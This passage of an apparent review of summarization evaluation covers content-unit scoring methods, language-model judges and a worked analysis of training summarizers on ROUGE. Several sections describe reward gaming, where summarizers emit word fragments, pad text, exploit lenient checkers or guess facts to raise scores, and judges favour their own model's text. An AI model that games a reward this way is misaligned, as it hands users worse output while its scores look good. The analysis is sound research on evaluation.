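|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail, test | 500 | 12 | 5,600 | 6,000 | 3 |
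| CNN/Daily Mail, validation | 1,000 | 8 | 11,600 | 8,000 | 1 |
| XSum, test | 500 | 8 | 2,300 | 4,000 | 3 |
| SamSum, test | 500 | 8 | 2,300 | 4,000 | 3 |

A CNN/Daily Mail reference has about 11 ACUs, while an XSum or SamSum reference has fewer than five. One disputed unit can therefore change an XSum summary's score by more than 0.2.

Asking about one small fact at a time makes people more consistent. The workers' agreement was 0.757 on summary scores and 0.753 on individual units, well above Bhandari and colleagues' 0.66. Agreement was only 0.27 when workers from the same pool instead rated each summary's similarity to the reference from 1 to 5.

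Liu and colleagues acknowledge that consistent answers can still be wrong. The agreement figures also apply only to matching. In a preliminary test, several people wrote units for the same references, and workers agreed about equally well whichever set they used. This is reassuring about matching, but it doesn't show whether different sets of units would give a summary the same score.

### How many summaries a comparison needs

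RoSE is large because small studies often can't distinguish between similar systems. Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference when one exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. To estimate it, Liu and colleagues simulated many smaller studies by drawing random samples of their annotated articles. For each pair of systems, they counted how often the difference in ACU scores was significant. They grouped the pairs by the difference in their ROUGE-1 recall.

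Human evaluations at the time typically used 50 to 100 documents. On CNN/Daily Mail, samples of that size reached 80% power only when the systems differed by more than 5 ROUGE-1 points. When the gap was 1 to 2 points, 100 documents gave about 20% power and 500 gave about 50%. The ROUGE gap is a rough proxy for the difference in coverage, but grouping the pairs of systems by their ACU scores gave the same pattern.

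Given these numbers, researchers who compare 100 summaries from before and after training on a new reward will probably find no significant difference, even if the training produced a modest but real improvement in coverage. Such a result is weak evidence that coverage stayed the same.

Few researchers check for this problem. Liu and colleagues looked at 55 summarization papers from 2022 and found that 39 included a human evaluation, none with a power analysis. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 more recent papers on generating longer texts, including summaries, and also found none that used a power analysis to choose the sample size. The median sample was 170 items, and fewer than half of the papers reported how well their annotators agreed.

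### What is lost without weights

ACUs all count equally. In the Bayern example, a summary that mentions only the manager, the day of the week and the megaphone would tie with one that reports the win, the score and the place in the semi-finals. The original Pyramid method would probably score the second summary higher, because more writers would mention the result. Liu and colleagues listed the missing weights as a limitation and hoped to explore weighting later. With several references, frequency can again measure importance. For example, GUCorpling's *propsal guidelines*, written for a corpus of many kinds of English text, grade each proposition by the proportion of summaries that mention it.

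Relying on one reference also makes the score depend on one person's choices, as Nenkova and Passonneau found with single-reference pyramids. *References Matter* reports similar evidence for automatic metrics on CNN/Daily Mail, using 100 articles with 11 human summaries each. When the researchers scored each human summary against the other ten, the highest and lowest ROUGE-1 scores for the same article were about 35 points apart on average. They also ranked systems by ROUGE 100 times, each time using one randomly chosen reference per article, and found only weak to moderate correlations between the rankings.

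Some of that instability comes from differences in wording, and ACUs should eliminate most of this part because people match them by meaning. The rest comes from different writers choosing different facts, which ACUs do not reduce.

### What counts as atomic

The definition of an atomic fact is also loose. In a footnote, Liu and colleagues concede that a practical definition may be impossible and say they use the term as a general concept. They argue that differences between annotators should not bias comparisons between systems, because all systems are scored against the same units.

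But even when two summaries are scored against the same units, the way the annotator divided the reference can determine which one scores higher. Suppose summary A contains only the first four Bayern units, about the match result, and summary B contains only the three about Müller's scoring record. A wins by 4/13 to 3/13. Another annotator might reasonably have written the match result as one unit, that Bayern beat Porto 6–1 in the Champions League on Tuesday. There would then be ten units, and B would win by 3/10 to 1/10. Splitting a fact into more units gives it more weight, so the protocol does weight facts, according to how much detail the reference gives and how finely the annotator divides it.

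These accidents matter most when the score has to pick the better of two summaries of one article, as it would in training.

### QAPyramid

In *QAPyramid*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) tried to replace the loose definition with a grammatical one. Their units are question-answer pairs, each covering one relation between a predicate (usually a verb) and another part of the sentence, such as who did something or what they did it to.

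QAPyramid also addresses the all-or-nothing credit of ACUs. One reference has the unit "British firm developed the vaccine". A system's summary mentions that the vaccine took 30 years to develop but not who developed it, so it gets no credit for that ACU. QAPyramid has one question about who developed the vaccine and another about what the firm developed, and the summary gets credit for the second.

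The researchers used the same 500 CNN/Daily Mail test articles as RoSE. Software found about 7.6 verbs per reference, and a crowd worker wrote up to five question-answer pairs about each verb. Two other workers checked every pair, and the researchers kept only those that both considered valid. The two checkers agreed 90.7% of the time. The final set had 8,652 pairs, about 17 per reference, compared with 11 ACUs. Crowd workers could therefore write the units, which the previous two teams had written themselves.

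The procedure still needed some expert help. About 10% of the data contained duplicate pairs, which the researchers removed by hand. They also wrote pairs themselves for about ten references that had too few, mainly because some sentences had no verb.

Workers then checked ten systems' summaries of 50 of the articles, and three people made each of the 8,910 judgments. Their agreement on whether a pair was present was 0.74, about the same as for ACUs. In 21% of cases, a summary expressed some but not all of a verb's pairs, and ACUs can miss this partial credit.

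Zhang and colleagues had to change the length penalty as well. It is based on the assumption that longer summaries express more units, but a language model sometimes gets stuck repeating a sentence. They multiplied the score by the fraction of the summary that isn't repetition and excluded repeated text from the penalty's word count. For their ten systems, the best value of $\alpha$ was 6 instead of 2, although the articles came from the same dataset.

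QAPyramid doesn't solve the other problems. It still relies on one reference, and every pair counts equally, so a fact's weight now depends on how many verbs and details the sentence has. The researchers also found that a summary can get credit for the same information more than once when the reference expresses it with several verbs. This is one reason QAPyramid scores were 0.10 to 0.15 higher than ACU scores for the five systems that had both. Another is that the instructions led workers to be more lenient.

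Those five systems also show how much the choice of unit matters. Kendall's correlation, which compares how two scores order each pair of items, was 0.8 between the systems' average ACU and QAPyramid scores, so the two scores ordered nine of the ten pairs of systems the same way. At the summary level, the correlation was only 0.435, although people produced both scores by checking the same summaries against the same references. ROUGE-1 recall had a slightly higher summary-level correlation with QAPyramid, 0.459. The sample is small, and ties probably lower the ACU figure, since two summaries of an article often express the same number of units. Even so, two careful human counts of content from one reference can often differ on which summary of an article covers more.

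## Letting software find and check the content units

Matching units by hand is far too slow for reinforcement learning. Writing them takes less work because it only has to be done once per article, before training begins. But at the two to five minutes per reference that Liu and colleagues needed, writing ACUs for the 287,226 training articles in CNN/Daily Mail would take about 9,600 to 24,000 hours. Researchers have therefore tried to automate both steps, and matching has turned out to be easier.

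### Checking whether a summary implies a unit

Deciding whether a summary expresses a unit is much like natural language inference, an older task in which a program reads two texts and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* introduced Lite2Pyramid, which keeps human-written units but leaves the checking to an entailment model, a language model trained on this task. The summary is the first text and the unit is the second. If $p_j$ is the model's probability that the summary implies unit $j$, and $w_j$ is the number of references that contain the unit, the score is

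$$\text{Lite2Pyramid} = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, p_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

With one reference, every weight is 1 and the score is simply the average probability.

Suppose three units have weights of 4, 2 and 1, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.10. The score is (3.8 + 0.8 + 0.1)/7, or 0.67. An annotator who found only the first unit would give 4/7, or 0.57. The difference is partial credit for facts that the summary probably doesn't express. A summarizer in training could earn more partial credit by hinting at facts without stating them.

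Human annotators had marked units only as present or absent, so the researchers merged "contradicts" and "neither" into a single "not present" class. A summary that gets a fact wrong therefore scores no lower than one that leaves it out.

The researchers took an entailment model already trained on several general datasets and trained it further on annotators' judgments about summaries. On the TAC 2008 data, this extra training raised the summary-level Pearson correlation with human Pyramid scores from 0.62 to 0.77. On Bhandari and colleagues' CNN/Daily Mail summaries, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.64, compared with 0.54 for the best of 15 existing metrics. The extra training made almost no difference on PyrXSum, a new set of 100 XSum articles with summaries from ten systems.

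Those figures come from tests on new articles, but with systems whose summaries the checker had already learned from. On systems it had not learned from, the checker was still the best metric at the summary level, but it was no longer the best at ranking systems on the CNN/Daily Mail and XSum data. Training keeps changing how a summarizer writes, so this second test is closer to the conditions in which a reward is used.

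The model checked 500 CNN/Daily Mail summaries in about 2.5 minutes on one graphics card of the time. At that rate, scoring 100,000 summaries would take a little over eight hours, so speed is not a serious obstacle.

### Extracting units from a reference

PyrEval, an earlier automatic version of the Pyramid method, works only with several references, so it can't score CNN/Daily Mail summaries. Even with four references, its better variant had lower summary-level correlations than ROUGE-1 (0.41 versus 0.62 on TAC 2008, and 0.53 versus 0.69 on TAC 2009).

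Lite3Pyramid, the fully automatic version of Lite2Pyramid, needs only one reference. It extracts units by semantic role labeling, which finds each verb in a sentence and identifies who did what to whom. For each phrase after the verb, the software makes a short sentence by joining that phrase to the verb and everything before it. On CNN/Daily Mail, it also replaces pronouns and alternative names with the name the reference uses first for that person. The entailment model checks the units, and the score is the average probability it assigns them.

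The method has trouble with facts that don't have their own verb. According to one XSum reference, the Netherlands midfielder Wesley Sneijder has joined the French Ligue 1 side Nice on a free transfer. The researchers wrote five units for it: he is a midfielder, he comes from the Netherlands, he has joined a Ligue 1 side, he has joined Nice, and the transfer was free. The sentence has one main verb, so the software produced only two units, that the Netherlands midfielder joined the French Ligue 1 side Nice and that he joined on a free transfer. A summary that omits his nationality may therefore lose credit for the move to Nice. XSum references had 4.8 human-written units on average but only 2.8 automatic ones.

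As a compromise, the researchers trained a small model to predict, from a sentence's length and grammar, how well its automatic units would match human ones. They then used automatic units for the half of the sentences with the better predicted matches and human units for the rest. The table gives summary-level Pearson correlations with human scores.

| Method | TAC 2008 | TAC 2009 | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
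|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Lite3Pyramid (automatic units) | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Half automatic, half human units | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Lite2Pyramid (human units) | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

Halving the human work barely reduced performance on three of the four datasets. On XSum, where the references pack several facts around one verb, it reduced performance by 0.10, and full automation removed all of the advantage over ROUGE.

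A model can also learn extraction from examples. *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Automatic Reference-Based Summarization Evaluation* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) introduces A2CU, a two-stage metric. A language model trained on the human-written ACUs in RoSE first writes out the ACUs in a reference. An entailment model then marks each unit as present or absent in the summary, and the score is the fraction present.

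The same researchers also built a faster metric, A3CU, which skips the units and predicts the final score directly from the reference and the summary. To train it, they had a summarizer write 12 summaries for each CNN/Daily Mail article and scored them with A2CU. A3CU was trained to reproduce those scores, then trained further on human scores. It takes 6% of A2CU's running time, which makes it attractive as a reward. But its scores don't show which facts the summary is supposed to contain, so mistakes are harder to notice.

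One variant of A2CU, whose checker also read the text that the units came from, shows the risk of testing a metric on a single dataset. On CNN/Daily Mail, the source of its training data, its summary-level Kendall correlation with human ACU scores was 0.555, about the same as the standard version's. The correlation fell to 0.202 on XSum and 0.275 on SamSum, below ROUGE-1's on both.

### When splitting sentences is enough

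In *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation*, Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues (2024) compared several extraction methods using the same entailment model. One of their new methods converts each sentence into a meaning graph, where nodes are events and things, and links are roles such as the person acting. It cuts the graph into one piece for each main participant in an event, then generates a sentence from each piece. From a sentence about a man recruited via Twitter to appear on a radio program, it produced two units, that he was recruited and that he will appear on the program, but neither mentioned Twitter. Their other method asks GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to write the units, with one worked example in the prompt.

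They also tried simply splitting the reference into sentences and treating each sentence as a unit. These are the summary-level Pearson correlations with human scores:

| Source of the units | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum | TAC 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Semantic role labeling | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Meaning graphs | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Sentence splitting | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.73 |

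The choice of units hardly mattered for ranking systems. Sentence splitting had system-level correlations of 0.93, 0.97 and 0.97 on the three datasets, compared with 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99 for human units. Even random strings of three to five words from the reference reached at least 0.90. Mistakes on single summaries mostly cancel out when scores are averaged over about 100 articles.

Splitting references into sentences also did well at the summary level on TAC 2009, where each topic has four references with about 27 sentences in total. It failed on XSum, where a reference in this test has about two short sentences. Each verdict then counts for about half the score, and a summary gets no credit for a sentence unless it implies everything in it. Someone choosing between finished systems can probably skip the extraction step, but the quality of the units matters a great deal for a reward on short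 summaries.

Quality ratings of content units don't reliably predict how well the units work. Raters found GPT-4's units about as well formed, informative and free of made-up content as the human-written ones, yet the human-written units did clearly better on XSum. Nawrath and colleagues suspect that the human-written units have some quality the raters didn't measure. Part of the gap may also come from the checker, which was trained on human-written units.

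### FineSurE: matching key facts to sentences

A general-purpose language model can check the units without special training. Song, Su and colleagues (2024) designed the measure FineSurE for this purpose. Its units are key facts, short sentences that each give one important piece of information and mention at most two or three entities. People write the key facts if possible. Otherwise, a prompted language model extracts them.

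The judge, GPT-4 in the main tests, receives the numbered sentences of a summary and the list of key facts. For each fact, it answers whether a reader could infer it from the summary and, if so, lists the sentences that support it. Let $K$ be the set of key facts, $S$ the set of summary sentences and $E$ the set of matched pairs. FineSurE's name for coverage is completeness, and it also measures conciseness:

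$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{|\{k \in K : (k,s) \in E \text{ for some } s\}|}{|K|}, \qquad \text{Conciseness} = \frac{|\{s \in S : (k,s) \in E \text{ for some } k\}|}{|S|}.$$

In Song and colleagues' example, a summary matches three of four key facts, so its completeness is 75%. Two of its three sentences support at least one key fact, so its conciseness is 2/3.

Conciseness is meant to penalize padding, but because it is measured in whole sentences, a summarizer could raise it by changing the punctuation. If the example summary joined its irrelevant sentence to a relevant one, both of its two sentences would support a key fact, and its conciseness would be 100% even though it was no shorter.

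The judge uses a separate prompt to check each sentence for factual errors. In the same example, only one of the three sentences is free of errors, so at least one of the two sentences credited with key facts also contains a mistake. The mistake may concern some other detail, but completeness alone doesn't reveal it.

Song and colleagues tested the measure on Bhandari and colleagues' CNN/Daily Mail data. Completeness had a summary-level Pearson correlation with the human counts of 0.688 when it used human key facts and 0.571 when it used facts extracted by GPT-4, still above ROUGE-1's 0.484. The two versions were much closer at ranking systems, with correlations of 0.949 and 0.905.

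The comparison with G-Eval, which asks GPT-4 for an overall rating instead of a verdict on each fact, is especially relevant to rewards. G-Eval ranked systems about as well as FineSurE with machine-extracted facts (0.908), but its summary-level correlation was only 0.314. FineSurE still did better when the researchers rewrote G-Eval's prompts to ask about completeness and include the key facts. Both methods used GPT-4, so the improvement seems to come from breaking the judgment into small questions.

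Results also depend on the judge model. Llama 3 70B, whose weights are public, reached 0.755 with human key facts, above GPT-4's 0.688. GPT-3.5 reached 0.509 and returned usable answers only three quarters of the time.

### Key facts from long conversations

A much larger evaluation also builds on FineSurE's matching procedure. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had 28 language models summarize 1,800 conversations, ranging from short chats to meetings and screenplays of up to 32,000 tokens.

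The key facts came from the conversation itself, not from a reference. Gemini 3 Pro first listed the important facts, then reviewed its list and rejected those it no longer classified as essential. The facts it kept went straight into the final set. Human experts reviewed only the 4,759 rejected facts, using the model's reasons and the most relevant parts of the conversation, and restored the 1,659 that they all agreed were key. Their agreement was 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, another scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

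The final set has 27,631 key facts, so the model alone approved about 94% of them. In this step, the experts could restore facts the model had wrongly rejected, but they could not remove unimportant facts it had kept or add important ones it had never listed. The procedure makes a large collection affordable, but it leaves Gemini to determine most of what counts as important.

A different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, did the matching. On 120 summaries with human labels, its macro F1 (the average of its F1 on matches and on non-matches) was 0.958, compared with 0.935 for GPT-4o. The annotators agreed well with each other, at a kappa of 0.86, but they could consult several language models on hard cases, so their labels may be somewhat closer to the models' answers than fully independent labels would be.

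These are some of the results, as percentages. Faithfulness is the share of a summary's facts that the conversation supports.

| Summaries | Completeness | Conciseness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7 | 80.5 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.7 | 83.8 | 95.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.7 | 83.4 | 95.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.1 | 75.8 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4o | 59.6 | 76.1 | 96.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 42.6 | 70.1 | 93.4 |
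| Human references | 39.1 | 65.4 | 81.6 |

Models that reason step by step before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1, covered more key facts than similar models that don't, such as DeepSeek-V3, but they were no more faithful and sometimes slightly less so. The models differed most on long conversations. When summarizing meetings, GPT-5 covered 80.7% of the key facts and GPT-4o covered 36.5%.

The human references covered fewer key facts than any of the models' summaries did. The references for meetings covered only 15.1%. Length explains some of this, since the models' prompt set no length limit, while many of the references are one to three sentences long. Still, a reward that counted units from these references would give no credit for most of what Zhou and colleagues consider important. The healthcare references, which are detailed clinical notes, covered 81.8%.

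Repeating the evaluation three times on 8,400 summaries gave almost the same scores, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.982 for completeness. Overall ratings can be far less stable. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, sampled GPT-4's ratings of the same summaries several times and found an alpha of 0.587, lower than the agreement between different human experts (0.659).

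### Agreement with human ACU counts

RoSE allows a direct comparison of these methods because its human scores are ACU counts. Liu and colleagues extended the original tests to language-model judges in 2023, and none of the automated judges beat ROUGE-1 on CNN/Daily Mail at the summary level. A year later, Stureborg and colleagues improved the prompt and used the newer GPT-4-Turbo, but their judge reached only 0.220. It rated each summary against the article, while ACUs come from the reference, so its ratings and the ACU counts partly measured different things.

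The table gives summary-level Kendall correlations, which usually run lower than Pearson correlations for the same data.

| Method | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum | SamSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judge, overall rating (G-Eval) | 0.274 | 0.185 | 0.405 |
| Lite3Pyramid | 0.452 | 0.245 | 0.467 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.468 | 0.293 | 0.439 |
| A2CU | 0.557 | 0.348 | 0.556 |
| A3CU | 0.564 | 0.319 | 0.474 |
| A2CU's scoring method with human-written ACUs | 0.647 | 0.450 | 0.621 |

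If there were no ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.468 would mean that ROUGE-1 puts about 73% of pairs of summaries in the same order as the human count. A3CU would get 78% right, and software checking human-written units 82%. Both improve on ROUGE-1, but as training rewards they would still favor the wrong summary in about one pair in five.

System-level correlations are again higher but less useful here. ROUGE-L and A3CU both reached 0.879 on CNN/Daily Mail. But when Liu and colleagues looked only at the one-sixth of system pairs with the closest ACU scores, Lite3Pyramid's correlation fell to 0.273 and ROUGE-1's to 0.091. Two versions of a summarizer, before and after a modest improvement, would often score this close together.

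These results are dated, and judges from 2025 and 2026 do well on individual verdicts. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, has a macro F1 of 0.958. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, Kumar (2026) labeled 100 items by hand for whether a disaster report contained a certain type of information. Gemini 3.7 Flash matched 91 of the labels, for a kappa of 0.80, though three other recent judges had kappas below 0.70. Agreement on single verdicts can't be converted into a summary-level correlation. If two summaries of an article differ by only one or two facts, a single wrong verdict can reverse their order even when the judge is nearly always right.

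### Errors that training can exploit

Occasional mistakes by the checker add noise to an evaluation, but training can make them more frequent. The summarizer tries many ways of writing, and the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well, including text the checker has scored too highly by mistake. An error that is rare in ordinary summaries could therefore become common.

A checker may give credit to a summary that mentions the right topic but omits the fact itself. In Kumar's study of disaster reports, two DeepSeek models wrote reports from social media posts, and judges scored them on 15 types of information that professional reports usually contain, such as casualties, funding and shelter. For Cyclone Idai, the best set of machine reports scored 0.827 with the Gemini judge, close to the professional reports' 0.821. But across three disasters, the machine reports contained only 5.4% to 11.0%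 of the figures in official reports from the same day.

The score barely reflected the absence of the official figures. The models were not really at fault for leaving them out, since most never appeared in the posts. Credit for empty headings doesn't explain the high score, because removing it lowered the score only to 0.824. Content units are a partial defense because they test whether a report gives a particular death toll, not just whether it covers casualties, but they work only if the checker requires the number.

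Judges can also respond to features that have nothing to do with content. Stureborg and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate how well summaries selected the important information, but withheld the articles, which should have made the task impossible. The correlation with experts' ratings fell only from 0.330 to 0.183, so the judge must have responded to some feature of the summaries that tends to accompany good selection. A summarizer could learn to produce that feature without selecting the important information well.

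Distorted facts are probably more dangerous, because a reader is worse off with a false statement than with a gap. "The chief executive fired the company" contains every word of the unit "The company fired the chief executive" but reverses its meaning. A good entailment model should reject it, but subtler changes, such as a suspect who becomes a convict or a plan that becomes a decision, are easier to miss. An average such as macro F1 combines these mistakes with harmless ones. The scoring rule also fails to discourage guessing. A summarizer that is unsure of a detail gets no credit for leaving it out, but if it guesses, it gets credit when the guess is right or the checker is lenient, and no penalty otherwise.

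A separate faithfulness score can penalize unsupported facts, but it is harder to automate. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 87.1% accuracy across supported and unsupported facts, and human annotators agreed less on this task (kappa 0.63) than on matching (kappa 0.86).

Finally, judges may favor text from their own model. Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, tested 20 automatic evaluators that score a summary by the probability a language model assigns to it. The evaluators tended to inflate the scores of summaries written by their own underlying model, especially when used without a reference. This bias is almost built into such scores, since a model assigns high probability to its own writing. But Stureborg and colleagues found a similar tendency in GPT-4's ordinary ratings. Compared with human experts, GPT-4 gave higher ratings to summaries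 that were probable under a related model and lower ratings to improbable ones.

A yes-or-no question about one fact leaves less room for such preferences than an overall rating does, though it may not remove them. They can also affect extraction, because a model may choose as key facts the ones that related models would also put in a summary. Zhou and colleagues did not use the exact models they evaluated for scoring, but Gemini 3 Pro chose the facts for a comparison that included five older Gemini models, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored two older DeepSeek models. The ranking for completeness barely changed when judges from two other developers, Zhipu AI and Moonshot, rescored 8,400 summaries. However, those developers also had models in the comparison, and all three judges used the same list of facts.

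## Training on ROUGE: higher scores and worse summaries

Well before they had language-model judges, researchers saw that training on a flawed score can raise the score while making the output worse. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a summarizer directly on ROUGE, which raised its ROUGE scores but lowered people's ratings of its summaries.

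Researchers had two reasons for wanting to replace ordinary supervised training. A supervised model learns to predict each next word from the preceding words of a human-written summary. In use, it has to continue its own text, so its mistakes can build up. Supervised training also treats the reference's exact wording as the only right answer, although an article has many good summaries. With a ROUGE reward, the model trains on its own text and gets some credit for other wordings and sentence orders.

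### The self-critical training step

Paulus and colleagues took their training algorithm from *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016). Rennie's team had used it to train a system that describes photographs, raising the best score on a public captioning benchmark from 104.9 to 114.7.

For each article $x$, the model writes two summaries. It produces the sample, $y^s$, by drawing each word at random according to its own probabilities. It produces the greedy summary, $\hat y$, by always taking the most probable next word. The program then scores both against the reference with ROUGE-L, written $r$ below, and computes the loss, which training tries to lower:

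$$L_{\text{rl}} = \big(r(\hat y) - r(y^s)\big)\sum_{t} \log p\big(y^s_t \mid y^s_1, \dots, y^s_{t-1}, x\big).$$

The sum is the log-probability of the whole sample. Suppose the greedy summary scores 0.36, the sample scores 0.42 and the sample's log-probability is −80. The loss is (0.36 − 0.42) × (−80) = 4.8. If the log-probability rose to −79, the loss would fall to 4.74, so lowering the loss makes the sample more probable. If the sample had scored below 0.36, the term in brackets would be positive, and lowering the loss would make the sample less probable.

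We can follow the same update at a single word. Suppose that at one position the model gave three possible words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the random draw picked the third. The network computes these probabilities from a raw score $s_w$ for each word $w$. Rennie and colleagues give the slope of the loss with respect to each raw score as

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{rl}}}{\partial s_w} = \big(r(y^s) - r(\hat y)\big)\big(p_w - 1_w\big),$$

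where $1_w$ is 1 for the word drawn and 0 for the others. The slopes are 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.030, 0.06 × 0.3 = 0.018 and 0.06 × (0.2 − 1) = −0.048. Training moves each raw score against its slope. With a step size of 1, the drawn word's probability rises from 0.200 to 0.212. Had the sample scored 0.30 instead of 0.42, the probability would have fallen to 0.188.

The greedy summary's ROUGE score serves as a baseline. ROUGE is never negative, so without a baseline, training would make every sample more probable, and good samples would just gain more than bad ones. Subtracting the greedy score leaves the average update unchanged and makes individual updates much less noisy.

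However, the bracket is one number for the whole summary, and it multiplies the log-probability of every word. If a sample gets the higher score because of a good opening, the update also raises the probability of any nonsense at the end.

### Results on CNN/Daily Mail

Paulus and colleagues first trained a model with the usual supervised loss. Starting from that model, they trained one version on the ROUGE-L loss alone and another on a mixture of the two losses. For the human evaluation, they picked 100 test articles at random. Five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it is) and relevance (how well it captures the important parts of the article). The workers saw the article, the reference summary and the models' summaries side by side, without knowing which summary was which. The table gives ROUGE F1 scores multiplied by 100.

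| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on ROUGE alone scored highest of the three on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. But the raters scored it lowest on both of their scales, and its readability was far below the others'. Its most common fault was a run of short, cut-off sentences toward the end of the summary.

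The paper gives no margins of error. Three of its authors later ran an evaluation of the same size and design, described below, with 95% intervals of about ±0.18. If the intervals here were similar, the 0.82 loss in relevance would be much too large to attribute to noise, while the mixture's 0.31 gain over supervised training would be only just too large.

The ROUGE-only model also beat the supervised one on a second dataset of *New York Times* articles, by 47.22 to 44.26 on ROUGE-1. The researchers reported no human ratings for this dataset, so someone reading only those results would see only an improvement.

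Summarization researchers had seen a milder form of this problem before. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, recall that teams in the DUC evaluations tuned their systems until the ROUGE scores matched those of human writers, while the human ratings hardly improved. Those teams adjusted their systems by hand, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts them automatically, at every word of every sample.

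### How fragments earn overlap

Paulus and colleagues print one example in full. The article is about the racing driver Jenson Button, who missed his 100th race for McLaren when his car's energy recovery system (ERS) failed. The 59-word reference summary reports this. It also says that Button spent much of the race commenting on Twitter, that Lewis Hamilton has out-qualified and finished ahead of his teammate Nico Rosberg all season, and that Formula 1 will race in Azerbaijan next year.

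The ROUGE-only summary begins with two proper sentences about Button's missed race and miserable weekend, then continues: "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain. Lewis Hamilton has." The rest consists of scraps such as "In 11 races" and "The race", and it ends with the single words "In" and "And", surrounded by stray periods. This summary has a ROUGE-1 score of 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the supervised model's summary and 44.00 for the mixture's.

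Counting the words by hand shows where the score comes from. The table counts each hyphenated word as one word and ignores punctuation, so its final ROUGE-1 figure differs slightly from the published one.

| Part of the summary | Words so far | Shared words | ROUGE-1 | Longest common subsequence | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opening sentences | 27 | 12 | 0.28 | 10 | 0.23 |
| Plus the fragments on Rosberg and Hamilton | 40 | 24 | 0.48 | 18 | 0.36 |
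| Plus the closing scraps | 51 | 27 | 0.49 | 20 | 0.36 |

Twelve of the 13 words in the middle fragments match the reference, a much higher rate than in the two good sentences. The matching words are mostly names and verbs from the reference's sentence about Hamilton. But the summary credits Button with Hamilton's achievements, and Button never started the race.

The closing scraps are almost pure junk, yet they cost nothing. F1 can be written as $2M/(C + R)$, where $M$ is the number of matches and $C$ and $R$ are the lengths of the candidate and the reference. If a model adds $k$ more words containing $m$ more matches, F1 rises whenever

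$$\frac{m}{k} > \frac{M}{C + R} = \frac{F_1}{2}.$$

At a ROUGE-L score of 0.36, adding words raises the score if more than 18% of them extend the common subsequence. In the scraps, 2 of the 11 words ("race" and "in") do, which is 18%, so the score doesn't change. A full sentence on a new topic could easily do worse than a handful of common words, because it also needs words that the reference may not contain. Precision penalizes extra length, but the penalty is weak for a middling summary.

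When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the model wrote summaries that almost always reached the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence. The same formula probably explains this. ROUGE-2 scores on this dataset are around 0.15, so an addition raises the score if just 7% or 8% of its word pairs match the reference summary. Almost any continuation that copies a phrase from the article has a fair chance of reaching that level, and the reward doesn't depend on finishing a sentence.

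All three summaries clearly express the same two facts from the reference, that Button missed his 100th race for McLaren and that the ERS was the cause. An annotator counting content units would probably score them about equally, unless the annotator was generous enough to piece together the Hamilton fact from the fragments. In this example, eight points of ROUGE-1 correspond to no clear gain in coverage. The supervised and mixed summaries aren't good either. The supervised one puts Button in Azerbaijan, and the mixed one makes him someone's teammate for "11 races in Bahrain".

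### The mixed loss

Paulus and colleagues expected trouble with readability, and the mixture was their remedy. It adds the supervised loss $L_{\text{ml}}$, which is the negative log-probability of the reference summary:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{rl}} + (1 - \gamma) L_{\text{ml}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984.$$

They reasoned that ROUGE measures shared words, while a language model is better at measuring whether text reads naturally. The supervised loss trains such a model by raising the probability of each next word in a reference. References consist of whole sentences, so this training makes the model less likely to end a sentence after "Lewis Hamilton has".

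The two losses are on different scales, so the supervised weight of 0.0016 understates that loss's influence. In the worked example, the ROUGE term multiplies each word's push by 0.06, while the supervised term always multiplies it by 1. After weighting, the supervised term is about 1/37 as strong as the ROUGE term, although the ratio of their weights is 1/624. The supervised term also pushes toward human-written sentences at every step, whereas the direction of the ROUGE term's push depends on which sample the model drew. Over many updates, a small steady push can outweigh a larger erratic one. This is probably why so little supervision was enough, although Paulus and colleagues didn't test it by varying the weight.

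ROUGE-only training raised the supervised model's ROUGE-1 score by 2.86 points. The mixture raised it by 1.57 points, and its ratings were slightly higher than the supervised model's.

Later results suggest that a mixed loss does not reliably fix the problem. Chaganty and colleagues got the supervised and mixed models' summaries from Paulus's team and had crowd workers correct the language. One mixed-loss summary, about the television series *Mad Men*, was so garbled that workers rewrote nearly all of it.

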